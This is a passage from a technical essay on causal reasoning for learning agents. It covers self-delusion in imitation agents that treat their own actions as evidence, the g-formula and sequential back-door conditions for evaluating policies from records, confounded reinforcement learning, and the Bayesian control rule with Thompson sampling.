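This gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 1/13. Both agents started at 1/5 and saw no reward, but the conditioning agent became more confident in arm 3. The pull alone raised its belief from 1/5 to 3/5, and the missing reward lowered it only to 1/3.

The agent's belief then affects its next action. In each round it pulls arm 3 with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × P(θ = 3), the average of the expert's policies weighted by the agent's beliefs. The probability of pulling arm 3 was 0.2 at the start and is now about 0.27 for the conditioning agent and 0.14 for the intervening one, so the conditioning agent has become more likely to repeat a choice that failed.

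Further failures make the gap wider. Measured against any one rival arm, each pull of arm 3 multiplies its odds by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 if the agent counts the pull as evidence. A missing reward multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. The conditioning agent's odds therefore double with every unrewarded pull:

| Unrewarded pulls of arm 3 in a row | P(θ = 3), conditioning | P(θ = 3), intervening |
|---|---|---|
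| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

If the conditioning agent pulls arm 3 a sixth time, it assigns probability 0.74 to a reward, while the intervening agent would assign 0.25. A newcomer to the prize-or-frog game who conditions on opening a box is overconfident in the same way, but the bandit agent is overconfident despite evidence against arm 3 from five earlier pulls.

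### Why the error feeds itself

A few unlucky observations can mislead any agent, so the important question is whether later rounds correct the mistake. Suppose that arm 1 is best, but the agent is already nearly sure that arm 3 is. It then behaves almost exactly like an expert for whom arm 3 is best, pulling arm 3 with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1.

The natural way to follow the contest between the two arms is through the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(θ = 3) / P(θ = 1). The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Evidence adds up on this scale, so one can separate the effect of counting the pull from the effect of the observation. Ortega and colleagues do not report these figures, but they follow from the mechanisms of their model:

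| Arm pulled | Probability | Change from counting the pull | Average change from the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 | 0.6 | +1.79 | −0.55 |
| Arm 1 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −0.55 |
| Arm 2, 4 or 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The observations favour the truth whether the agent pulls arm 3 or arm 1. Averaged over the agent's pulls, they lower the log-odds of arm 3, the wrong arm, by about 0.38 nats a round. Under conditioning, the agent also treats its own pulls as evidence. This raises the log-odds by (0.6 − 0.1) × 1.79, or about 0.90 nats a round, because the agent pulls arm 3 far more often than arm 1. The log-odds of arm 3 therefore grow by about 0.51 nats a round. Under intervention, only the observations count, so the log-odds shrink by about 0.38 nats a round.

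The false belief makes the agent pull arm 3 more often, and the agent then treats those pulls as evidence for the belief. An intervening agent can also become convinced for a while that the wrong arm is best, but its later observations tend to correct the mistake. A conditioning agent receives the same observations, but the evidence it takes from its own pulls outweighs them.

The agent starts with equal beliefs, and at first they move in the right direction on average. It pulls arms 1 and 3 equally often, so the effects of the two kinds of pull cancel out on average, and the observations favour arm 1. Once the agent is about 1.9 times as likely to pull arm 3 as arm 1, its beliefs move in the wrong direction on average, although it may still recover by chance. Starting from equal beliefs, one rewarded pull of arm 3, or two unrewarded ones in a row, is enough to take the agent past that point.

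### What the experiments found

Ortega and colleagues print three twenty-round runs each for conditioning and intervening agents, with arm 1 as the best arm. The first conditioning agent pulled arm 3, tried arm 4 once, and then pulled arm 3 eighteen times in a row, collecting four rewards. The second settled on arm 1 after five rounds. The third mostly pulled arm 2. The intervening agents tried more arms early on, and all three came to favour arm 1, which they pulled in 25 of their combined last 30 rounds.

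Six runs are weak evidence about which method is better. Four ended on the best arm, including all three intervening runs. If the two methods were equally good, all three intervening runs would still be among those four one time in five by chance.

The runs also fit the stated model poorly, so they are better read as an illustration of the mechanism than as a test of it. Even an agent that is certain of an arm should pull it only 60% of the time, as the expert does, so eighteen pulls in a row have a probability of at most 0.6^18, or about 1 in 10,000. The intervening agents' 25 pulls out of 30 are also high, since the expert would average 18. Perhaps the program always pulled the arm it currently believed was best, without imitating the expert's lapses.

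Later work by Vuorio and colleagues on the same bandit is more convincing. They trained a recurrent neural network, which has a memory for earlier rounds, to predict the expert's actions, a method called behavioural cloning. They used episodes of 100 rounds and averaged the results over ten independent training runs. On histories that the expert had produced, the network's probability of choosing the best arm closely matched the exact conditional calculation. When the network chose the actions itself, it still followed the exact conditional policy closely, and that policy did much worse than the expert. Poor training therefore cannot explain the failure, and predicting the expert more accurately would not have fixed it.

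Swamy and colleagues tested longer runs, in which each pull returns a plus or a minus that is wrong with a fixed probability. The agent computes its beliefs exactly, either treating its own actions as evidence (conditioning) or not (intervening). The study ran 100 trials of 2,000 rounds at each setting of feedback and expert reliability. Where conditioning failed, the agent picked an arm at random in the first round and kept returning to it despite the feedback, so it was right in about one episode in five. The intervening agent matched the expert at every setting except the one where the feedback was pure noise.

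Swamy and colleagues call this repetition "latching", and note that engineers had already seen it in imitation-trained driving systems, which repeated their previous steering, braking or acceleration. These cases may not all have the same cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, from 2026, discusses an imitator whose inputs include the car's dashboard. A hazard makes the human driver brake, the brake light comes on, and the driver goes on braking. The imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is on, and would then keep braking after it had braked once for any reason.

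Vuorio and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because its original formulation assumes that nothing relevant is hidden from the imitator. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) groups the two problems together by treating the hazard as an unseen common cause. The second reading has some merit, since the light results from the car's own action but the car treats it as evidence about the road. Marking the braking as an intervention would help only if the model also included the effect of braking on the light.

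### What determines the size of the error

The size of the error depends on how much the expert's actions reveal about θ compared with how much the observations reveal. In the bandit, a pull changes the odds between two arms by a factor of 6 and an observation changes them by a factor of 3, so the pulls outweigh the observations.

If the expert stays the same but the best arm gives a reward with probability r and the others with probability 1 − r, each observation changes the odds by a factor of r / (1 − r). Repeating the log-odds calculation shows that near-certainty about a wrong arm sustains itself as long as this factor is below 6, or equivalently r is below 6/7 (about 86%). If the best arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%, the observations would on average move even an agent that was nearly certain of a wrong arm back towards the truth.

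This agrees with what the two groups found when they varied the settings. Vuorio and colleagues report that the conditional policy matched the expert only when the expert's choices were noisier than the environment. Swamy and colleagues found sharp boundaries, where a slight change in either error rate separated success from failure, and they worry that this makes the problem hard to predict. One can calculate the boundary in advance for the bandit, but not for a driving system, because nobody knows the corresponding probabilities.

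A more skilled expert makes the delusion worse. If the expert pulled the arms at random, the pulls would be no evidence about θ, and conditioning on them would do no harm. If the expert always pulled the best arm, the agent's first pull would make it certain of θ, and no run of failures could change its mind, because every other value of θ would have probability zero. Designers usually want demonstrations from reliable experts, but when θ is hidden and observations are noisy, those demonstrations most mislead an agent that conditions on its own actions.

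The observations may also be informative in some situations and useless in others. Vuorio and colleagues mention the case in which the latent variable always affects the expert's behaviour but affects the environment only in some places. Ice on a straight road may be an example. A driver who knows about the ice slows down long before it affects how the car moves. Until the car has to brake or turn, an agent driving it may have no apparent evidence of ice except its own speed.

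## When do seeing and doing give the same answer?

In the prize-or-frog game, a prize is 90% likely after one sees the expert open box 1, but only 50% likely after one opens it oneself. The difference comes from the arrow from θ to the action, which creates a back-door path. Such a path starts with an arrow pointing into the action and ends at the outcome. Here it runs from a through θ to o. *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (Pearl and Robins, 1995) gives the general rule that intervening on a variable gives the same probabilities for the outcome as passively observing it if the variables one already knows block every back-door path. Knowing a common cause blocks the path through it.

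### When the latent variable does no harm

The simplest case is when everyone can see θ. Someone who knows that the prize is in box 1 expects to find it there whoever opens the box, so the expert's choice gives them no further information about where it is. Ortega and colleagues write this as P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a)). An agent that knows θ still intervenes when it acts, but its forecast is the same as if it had only observed the action.

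Seeing and doing often give the same answer once we know the information the expert acted on. Suppose the expert cannot see the prize and relies on a label that names the right box 90% of the time. The expert opens the labelled box 80% of the time, and the exceptions have nothing to do with the prize. Someone who sees the expert open box 1, but not the label, should assign a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 to the prize being there. Someone who opens box 1 without reading the label has a 0.5 chance of finding the prize. If both can read the label and it names box 1, the probability is 0.9 for both, even though neither knows θ.

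If the record includes the label, it also gives the right answer for a newcomer who cannot read the label. Back-door adjustment averages box 1's success rates under the two labels, weighted by how common each label is overall, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The figure of 0.74 comes from weighting the same two rates by how common each label is when the expert opens box 1.

Seeing and doing also agree if θ has no influence on the action. If a person opens boxes at random, their choices carry no information about the prize, so the success rate in a record of their play needs no adjustment. Randomised experiments have this property by design. The log of an agent whose policy reads only the history has it too, because θ can affect the agent's actions only through observations that are in the log. Such an agent can learn to forecast its environment from its own log by ordinary conditioning.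 The imitator in the five-armed bandit went wrong because its model described an expert whose pulls depended directly on θ.

Finally, observations may reveal θ. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations are often rich enough to identify the task implicitly, as when a car's camera shows snow on the road. Suppose the odds that the prize is in box 1 have reached 10,000 to 1. An agent that wrongly counts its own choice as evidence multiplies or divides those odds by 9, which moves the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999 or 0.9991. Neither change matters much. However, this protects an agent only once the observations have largely revealed θ, and the bandit agent could settle on a wrong arm after one or two pulls.

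### Actions as inputs

Self-delusion rarely appears in the equations of control theory or reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. Ortega and colleagues explain that these fields leave the agent out of the probabilistic model. The model is a family of distributions, one for each action, and a control engineer who "conditions" on an action is using it as an input to select one of them. The posterior is then proportional to P(θ) × P(o | θ, a), as under do(a). The model contains no probability P(a | θ), so nobody can update θ on the action by mistake.

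Leonard Savage's decision theory follows the same convention. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe it as a function that takes an action a and returns a distribution P_a over outcomes. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

choose a to maximise Σ_o P_a(o) × u(o)

where u(o) is the utility of outcome o. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, gives the example of a person with a headache who is considering two aspirins. The decision has no probability distribution, since the person is about to make it. To decide well, they need only two distributions for how long the headache will last, one if they take the aspirins and one if they don't.

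The convention does not specify where these distributions come from. An engineer who derives them from the laws of motion gets the interventional ones. An analyst who estimates P_1 from the expert's record, using how often the expert found a prize when opening box 1, gets 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the notation does not reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues also note that if a latent variable influences the agent's own action, Savage's rule does not settle whether P_a should be P(o | do(a)) or P(o | a), and causal and evidential decision theory give different answers.

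### Regime indicators

Dawid deals with this by adding a variable for the circumstances in which the data arise. For a treatment T and a response Y, his regime indicator F is 1 when somebody imposes the treatment, 0 when somebody imposes the control, and ∅ when an outside source chooses in its own way. Like an action in control theory, F has no probability distribution, but every probability must be stated for a particular regime.

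Observational data answer a decision-maker's question directly if

Y ⊥ F | T

which one reads as "Y is independent of F given T". Once one knows which treatment a patient had, it makes no further difference to the response whether somebody imposed it. The prize-or-frog game fails this test, because it matters whether the expert chose the box. The game with the label passes it if the label stands next to T behind the bar.

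This makes the causal assumption explicit, as a claim that a particular distribution is the same across regimes. Dawid holds that a causal graph should express only claims of this kind, so he gives the direction of its arrows no further causal meaning. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) extends the device to whole strategies.

Regimes can also differ without any confounder. Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, imagine an experiment that selects pupils for extra tutoring at home. Being selected exposes the family to different procedures and expectations than if the pupil had asked for the tutoring, so the same lessons may have a different effect. The do-operator assumes that an intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the rest alone, but a real intervention may change others too. Dawid and Didelez stress that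 data from one regime can never establish that another would behave the same way.

### When treatment and confounder affect each other

With repeated decisions, the variable that one needs to adjust for may result from an earlier action. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) work through a hypothetical trial with 32,000 HIV patients that has the form of an interaction sequence. The first action a1, treatment or no treatment, is chosen by a coin toss. The observation o1 is the patient's CD4 count a month later, a measure of immune cells that can be high or low. For the second action a2, the trial again assigns treatment or no treatment, with a probability of treatment of 0.4 if the count is high and 0.8 if it is low. The final observation o2 is a health score, where higher is better.

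| First treatment | CD4 count | Second treatment | Patients | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | No | 2,400 | 84 |
| No | High | Yes | 1,600 | 84 |
| No | Low | No | 2,400 | 52 |
| No | Low | Yes | 9,600 | 52 |
| Yes | High | No | 4,800 | 76 |
| Yes | High | Yes | 3,200 | 76 |
| Yes | Low | No | 1,600 | 44 |
| Yes | Low | Yes | 6,400 | 44 |

The treatment has no effect on anyone's score. In the table, patients with the same first treatment and the same count have the same mean score with or without the second treatment. The two halves of the trial, 16,000 patients with the first treatment and 16,000 without it, both average 60.

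An analyst might compare "always treat" with "never treat" by comparing the patients who were treated in those ways. The 9,600 patients treated twice average 54.7 and the 4,800 never treated average 68, so treatment appears to do harm. The difference of −13.3 arises because, in the trial, the second treatment went mostly to patients with low counts, who were sicker.

Comparing patients with the same count, which statisticians call stratification, does not give the correct answer of zero. Among patients with high counts, those treated twice average 76 and those never treated average 84. Among patients with low counts, the averages are 44 and 52. The difference is −8 in both groups, so any weighted average of the two differences is also −8.

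The cause is a latent variable θ, the severity of the patient's immune damage, which affects both the count and the final score. Hernán and Robins give no numbers for it, but the following assumed values reproduce the table exactly. Half the patients have severe damage and average a score of 20, while the other half have mild damage and average 100. Without the first treatment, the count is low in 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. With the treatment, these figures fall to 70% and 30%.

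The first treatment raises counts, so a patient whose count is low despite it probably has severe damage. By Bayes' rule, the probability of severe damage is 0.7 for a treated patient with a low count and 0.6 for an untreated one. Among patients with high counts, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. At either count, the share of severe cases is ten percentage points higher in the treated group. Since the two kinds of case differ by 80 points, the treated group's average is 8 points lower. A doctor would be right to draw this inference about a patient, but the treatment does not cause the 8-point difference.

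In the causal graph, the first treatment and θ both have arrows into the count, so the count is a collider on the path between them. A collider blocks a path until the analyst conditions on it. If the analyst ignores the count, the second treatment remains confounded, but holding the count fixed creates a spurious link between the first treatment and the score. Including the count in an ordinary regression does not help, because the regression also compares patients with equal counts.

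### The g-formula

The epidemiologist James Robins published the solution in 1986. It follows from the truncated factorisation, with θ included. Intervening on both treatments deletes their mechanisms and leaves

P(o2 | do(a1, a2)) = Σ_o1 Σ_θ P(θ) × P(o1 | θ, a1) × P(o2 | θ, a1, o1, a2)

This still contains θ, which is not in the record. Two facts about the trial make it possible to remove it.

First, a coin toss decided a1, so P(θ) = P(θ | a1). The product P(θ) × P(o1 | θ, a1) is then the joint probability of θ and o1 given a1, which one can also write as P(o1 | a1) × P(θ | a1, o1). Then there is the second treatment, which depended only on the count and on chance. Given a1 and o1, it carries no further information about θ, so P(θ | a1, o1) = P(θ | a1, o1, a2). Putting this in and summing over θ turns the last factor into P(o2 | a1, o1, a2). The result is the g-formula for two steps:

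P(o2 | do(a1, a2)) = Σ_o1 P(o1 | a1) × P(o2 | a1, o1, a2)

Every term on the right-hand side of the g-formula can be estimated from the record. The ordinary conditional probability P(o2 | a1, a2) is the same sum with P(o1 | a1, a2) in place of P(o1 | a1), because conditioning on a2 makes the second treatment evidence about the earlier count. The product inside the g-formula's sum is the causally conditioned probability of the observations.

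In the trial, half the patients who had the first treatment had low counts, as did three quarters of those who did not. The average scores are therefore

- always treat: 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60
- never treat: 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60

and the effect is zero.

| Comparison | Always treat | Never treat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the count | 54.7 | 68.0 | −13.3 |
| Within high counts | 76 | 84 | −8 |
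| Within low counts | 44 | 52 | −8 |
| g-formula | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The g-formula averages each plan's scores over the counts that the plan's first step produces, then compares the averages. It never compares a treated patient with an untreated one at the same count.

We can get the same answer by dividing each path's probability by the probabilities of its actions, as in the prize-or-frog game. Epidemiologists call this inverse probability weighting. A patient with a high count had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of receiving both treatments, so each of the 3,200 who received both gets a weight of 5. A patient with a low count had a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so each of the 6,400 gets a weight of 2.5. Each group then has a weighted size of 16,000, and the average over both groups is again 60.

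### Conditions for evaluating a policy from a record

Pearl and Robins turned the reasoning behind the g-formula into a test on causal graphs called the sequential back-door condition. For each action in turn, the test requires a set of recorded variables that the action does not influence. Together with the earlier actions and their sets, these variables must block every back-door path from the action to the outcome. This check leaves out the arrows into all later actions, because the plan will fix those actions. If every action has such a set, the g-formula with these sets gives the effect of the plan.

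Their example is bactrim, a drug that prevents a type of pneumonia common in AIDS patients. Doctors chose the first dose based on the patient's earlier pneumonia, which nobody recorded. They chose the second after seeing the first dose and whether pneumonia had occurred since. The patient's immune status, also unrecorded, affects both the new pneumonia and survival. The first dose needs no adjustment, because the earlier pneumonia does not affect survival once the plan fixes both doses. The second dose requires adjusting for the new pneumonia. Since that was recorded, one can evaluate any fixed pair of doses, even though the earlier pneumonia and immune status were not.

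A bad choice of set for one action can leave no valid set for a later one. Pearl and Robins prove that this never happens if each set contains no unnecessary variables, provided that a valid sequence of sets exists. The existence of such a sequence is sufficient but not necessary for working out an effect, because some effects can be worked out only by conditioning on variables that an action influences. More general algorithms cover such cases, and *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) applies them to policies that respond to observations.

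Statisticians usually state the requirement without a graph and call it sequential ignorability, sequential exchangeability or "no unmeasured confounding". Among cases with the same recorded history, the next action must be independent of the outcome that the policy under study would have produced. This holds if whoever chose the actions used only the recorded history and chance. Hernán and Robins warn that we cannot tell from the data whether it holds, because the same record can arise with or without an arrow from θ into the actions.

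The record of past actions also has to be accurate. If the trial's doctors had considered the first treatment when choosing the second, and patients later misremembered whether they had received the first, the second treatment could appear to have an effect even if it had none.

The other requirement, positivity, is that any action the policy would take after a history it can reach must have occurred after that history in the record. Suppose the doctors had treated every patient with a low count. The third and seventh rows of the table would then be empty, and nobody could evaluate "never treat", which needs the third. "Treat only if the count is low" could still be evaluated, because it uses only the first and fourth rows. Over many rounds, positivity may hold in principle, but the record may include too few patients treated as the policy prescribes. If the doctors' choices matched a policy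 half the time in each of ten rounds, only about one patient in a thousand would have been treated that way throughout.

Dawid and Didelez use regimes to express the same idea. Their condition, simple stability, requires each observation to have the same distribution, given the recorded past, in the observational regime and under every policy of interest. With positivity as well, they can evaluate a policy by working backwards from the end. They take the mean outcome for every complete history, average over the last action using the policy's probabilities, average over the observation before it using the record's probabilities, and continue until they reach the start. Planners use the same backward calculation in dynamic programming.

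Simple stability may be hard to defend directly when there are latent variables. Dawid and Didelez start from a model that includes these variables and look for conditions that make them harmless. One is sequential randomisation, where the latent variables do not influence the actions once the recorded past is known. The other is sequential irrelevance, where they do not influence the later observations. Each condition removes one of the two links that a confounder needs.

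A record may be enough to determine the results of some policies but not others. Hernán and Robins consider an unrecorded clinic visit that influenced both the first treatment and the measured CD4 count, but not the patient's health. The g-formula still gives the right answer for "always treat" and "never treat", even though P(o1 | a1) no longer gives the first treatment's effect on the count, because the errors in the formula's parts cancel in the sum. If a policy chooses the second treatment based on the count, the errors do not cancel, and the record cannot determine the result.

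### What remains when the conditions fail

Without these conditions, the recorded data may still narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose an analyst has only the boxes and findings from the prize-or-frog game and wants the chance of a prize after do(a = 1). In 45% of plays, the player opened box 1 and found the prize, and in 5% the player opened it and found the frog. In the other 50%, the player opened box 2, and with no further assumptions, opening box 1 could have revealed either the prize or the frog. The chance is therefore between 0.45 and 0.95. This range includes both the 0.5 chance for a newcomer in the expert's game and the 0.9 chance in the game where a host places the prize after the choice.

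Assumptions narrow the range. If the prize was in place before anyone chose, then whenever box 2 held the frog, box 1 held the prize. That adds 0.05 to the 0.45 and gives exactly 0.5. Without assumptions, the range widens quickly as sequences get longer, because its width is the share of cases that did not follow the plan. With ten rounds and even odds on each action, it covers almost all of the interval from 0 to 1.

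Sensitivity analysis is a compromise in which the analyst sets a limit on how strongly latent variables could distort the comparison, then calculates the range of values compatible with that limit. In the box game, if the analyst assumes that box 1 held the prize in at most 30% of the plays where somebody opened box 2, the upper end of the range falls from 0.95 to 0.60. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting more data when the range is wide. A narrow range is reassuring only if the assumed limit is believable, and the analyst cannot get that limit from the record.

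Another approach uses an instrument, which is a variable that influences the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no cause with the outcome. Hernán and Robins use the price of cigarettes to estimate how much weight people gain when they quit smoking. In states with high prices, 25.8% of smokers quit, compared with 19.5% elsewhere, and average weight gain was 0.15 kg higher. Dividing 0.15 by the difference in quitting, 0.063, gives 2.4 kg per person who quits. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from −36.5 to 41.3 kg, because prices had little influence on quitting.

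More data would narrow the interval but would not remove the need for a further assumption. If everyone who quits at low prices would also quit at high ones, the 2.4 kg applies to people who quit because of the price. Applying it to everyone requires assuming that the effect of quitting does not vary in certain ways with the latent variables, which no amount of data can confirm.

Until recently, reinforcement learning researchers had little reason to study these problems. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the learner usually chose the actions itself, so researchers assumed there was no confounding. That assumption may not hold when the learner uses other people's records, because it did not choose the recorded actions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can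 be expensive or impossible, and it separates the process that generated the data from the one in which the new policy will act.

The standard model for this setting is the confounded Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the confounded version by adding a latent variable to each round, drawn afresh given the state. The recorded policy depends on this variable, but the new policy can use only the state. Evaluating the new policy requires the interventional probabilities of moving from state to state. The fresh draw makes this model simpler than one with a fixed θ because, once the current state is known, earlier rounds give no further information about the current latent variable.

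*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) demonstrates the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The recorded controller received all eleven measurements of the robot's state, and the new one received all but the angle of the thigh joint. Leading methods for learning from records performed poorly in this setting. The paper proposes using the confounded record only to add hints to the reward, after which the new controller learns by acting.

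Proxies, recorded variables that reflect the latent one, can help. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhou and Gu showed that one can still construct valid intervals for a policy's value under suitable assumptions about proxies or instruments. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a policy that uses a proxy with one that ignores it in three simulated one-step tasks. The policy with the proxy earned more reward, and its advantage grew as the confounding became stronger. This is modest evidence that using a proxy corrects for confounding, because that policy also had more information to act on.

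The most reliable remedy is to experiment. A hundred plays by newcomers who open boxes at random would be enough to tell the expert's game from the host's. For longer sequences, an experimenter can randomise each action with known probabilities that depend only on the recorded history, as in the HIV trial. Sequential ignorability then holds by design, and the g-formula can evaluate any policy whose actions occur often enough in the data, without a separate trial for each policy. Hernán and Robins note that such experiments are uncommon.

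## How can an agent adapt to an unknown task if its own actions tell it nothing?

An agent that does not treat its own choices as evidence can still learn from what happens after them. Ortega and Braun turn this into a general method for adaptive control, the problem of acting well in an environment whose behaviour is not fully known. Their examples include aiming a cannon without instruments to measure the weather and escaping a maze without a map.

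The designer wants one agent that stays close to the right expert without knowing which task will come up. An expert here is a policy that works well in one task θ, together with a correct forecast of the observations in that task.

### Deriving the Bayesian control rule

Relative entropy measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

D(p, q) = Σ_x p(x) × log2(p(x) / q(x))

Relative entropy is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the game where players shake boxes, the expert picks the right box with probability 0.9. If the prize is in box 1 and the agent behaves like the expert for box 2, the relative entropy of its actions is 0.9 × log2(9) + 0.1 × log2(1/9), or about 2.5 bits per round.

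Ortega and Braun calculate the relative entropy of the agent's actions and forecasts from the right expert's in every round. They average it over histories and tasks, add up the rounds, and look for the agent with the smallest total. Relative entropy is a difference of two logarithms, and only one of them depends on the agent. For the action in a given round, the part that matters is

−Σ_θ Σ_past P(θ) × P(past | θ) × Σ_a P(a | θ, past) × log2 R(a | past)

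where R is the policy they are looking for. By Bayes' rule, P(θ) × P(past | θ) equals P(past) × P(θ | past). Substituting this and summing over θ gives

−Σ_past P(past) × Σ_a P(a | past) × log2 R(a | past)

For each past, the inner sum is smallest when R(a | past) equals P(a | past). The best policy therefore averages the experts' policies, weighting each by the posterior probability of its task.

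This argument works whether past actions count as observations or as interventions, but the posterior differs. If they count as observations, P(past | θ) includes the probability that the expert for θ would have taken each past action. The solution is then the Bayesian mixture that learns from its own actions and can delude itself. If they count as interventions, those factors are all 1, and only the probabilities of the observations remain. Theorem 1 in Ortega and Braun's paper states that the unique solution is then

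P(a_t+1 | do(a_1:t), o_1:t) = Σ_θ P(a_t+1 | θ, a_1:t, o_1:t) × P(θ | do(a_1:t), o_1:t)

This is the Bayesian control rule. Its posterior follows the recursion for mixed histories, in which only observations change the weights. The agent forecasts observations with the same weighted average.

Suppose the agent has shaken box 1 once and heard a rattle. Treating the shake as an intervention gives a probability of 2/3 that the prize is in box 1, so the rule shakes box 1 again with probability 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.63. The table compares this with two alternatives, using the same beliefs of 2/3 and 1/3 to average over the experts:

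| How the agent chooses its second shake | Probability of box 1 | Expected relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian control rule | 0.63 | 0.48 bits |
| Mixture that also counts its first shake as evidence | 0.86 | 0.70 bits |
| Copying the more probable expert | 0.90 | 0.85 bits |

An agent that commits to the more probable expert loses nothing if the guess is right and 2.5 bits if it is wrong, so hedging is better on average.

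Ortega and Braun's criterion assumes that past actions count as interventions, so the derivation does not prove that they should. The reason to make this assumption is that the agent otherwise falls into self-delusion. Ortega and Braun show this in a small simulation with two tasks. The expert for one task chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the expert for the other reverses these probabilities. The observations differ much less between the tasks, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The Bayesian mixture converged to the right expert in some runs and to the wrong one, about 2.65 bits away, in others. An agent using the control rule always converged to the right expert.

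The rule is slower, however. The observations are so uninformative that the agent should need roughly 60 rounds on average to go from even odds to 99% certainty. The mixture reaches certainty within a few rounds, but it should settle on the wrong task a little under half the time.

### Thompson sampling

An agent can follow the rule without computing the weighted average. Each round, it draws one task at random from the posterior and acts as that task's expert would. This gives each action the same probability as the formula does. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, identify this procedure with a method that Thompson proposed in 1933 for drug trials. Thompson wanted to find the better of two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. If the evidence gave the first drug a 70% chance of being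 better, he suggested giving it to 70% of the next patients and the other drug to 30%, so an unlucky start would never permanently rule out a good drug.

In a bandit whose levers pay out with unknown probabilities, the procedure takes a few lines of code. If every payout rate was equally plausible at the start, the posterior for a lever with r rewards and f failures is a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and f + 1. The agent draws one possible payout rate for each lever from its posterior and pulls the lever with the highest draw. If there are two levers, and one has paid out on its only pull while the other is untried, the agent pulls the first with probability 2/3.

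Matching choices to probabilities in this way can look irrational. If a light is known to flash red 70% of the time and green 30%, someone who guesses red 70% of the time and green 30% will be right only 58% of the time, while someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time. People and animals often match probabilities in such experiments. Ortega and Braun agree that matching is a mistake when the probabilities are known, but in Thompson's problem they are unknown, and trying the less promising drug provides evidence about them.

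The tasks can also differ in their causal structure. Ortega and Braun describe a device with a green and a red light, where either green influences red or red influences green. The probabilities are the same as in the weather and barometer example, so seeing both lights on does not favour either hypothesis. If the agent itself switches the green light on and the red light is also on, the probability that green influences red rises from 1/2 to 3/5. This evidence comes from the red light's response, not from the agent's decision to use the switch. In ten simulated runs for each structure, the agent identified the right one with high confidence.

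### When the agent converges to the right expert

The control rule does not always lead to the right expert's policy. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, prove that it does so if the number of tasks is finite and two conditions hold. They follow the evidence against each wrong task θ with a running total, which they call a divergence process:

d_t = Σ ln(P(o | θ*, past, a) / P(o | θ, past, a))

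Here θ* is the true task, and the sum runs over all rounds up to t. The posterior probability of θ is at most P(θ) / P(θ*) × e^(−d_t), so it goes to zero if d_t grows without limit. In the shaking game with the prize in box 1, a rattle from box 1 adds ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 to d_t, and silence subtracts 1.10. Rattles from box 1 are four times as common as silence, so each shake of it adds 0.33 on average. Each shake of box 2 adds 0.38 on average.

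How fast the total grows generally depends on the policy that produces the actions, and under some policies it may not grow at all. Because the agent switches between experts from round to round, Ortega and Braun split the total into one part per expert, covering the rounds in which the agent followed that expert's policy. Each part is non-negative on average, because the true task's forecasts are the best on average under any policy.

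The first condition, boundedness, requires that for any level of confidence short of certainty, each part stays within a fixed distance of its average, however long the interaction lasts. This prevents a long run of misleading observations from driving the posterior probability of the true task to zero, so the agent keeps drawing the right expert from time to time.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) calls the conditions for this proof "arguably quite strong". Read literally, boundedness rules out even the shaking game, in which an agent clearly does learn where the prize is. The total after n shakes typically differs from its average by an amount proportional to √n, which eventually exceeds any fixed distance. Some of what boundedness provides is available without it. Leike and colleagues use an earlier result that,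 under any policy, the posterior probability of the true environment almost surely does not go to zero.

The agent must keep the true task under consideration and also gather evidence against the others. Ortega and Braun illustrate the difficulty with three hypotheses about an environment that has two regions, A and B. The first hypothesis is true, the second agrees with it in A but not in B, and the third is wrong everywhere. If the second hypothesis's policy never leaves A, an agent following it will soon reject the third hypothesis but will never find evidence against the second. To find such evidence, it has to follow the first hypothesis's policy long enough to reach B. Nobody knows in advance how long that is, so the agent must sometimes follow the right policy for many rounds in a row.

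The core of the true task is the set of tasks that the agent cannot distinguish from the true task while following the true task's policy. Ortega and Braun prove that, given boundedness, the posterior probability of every task outside the core goes to zero. A wrong task inside the core may still keep a substantial probability forever.

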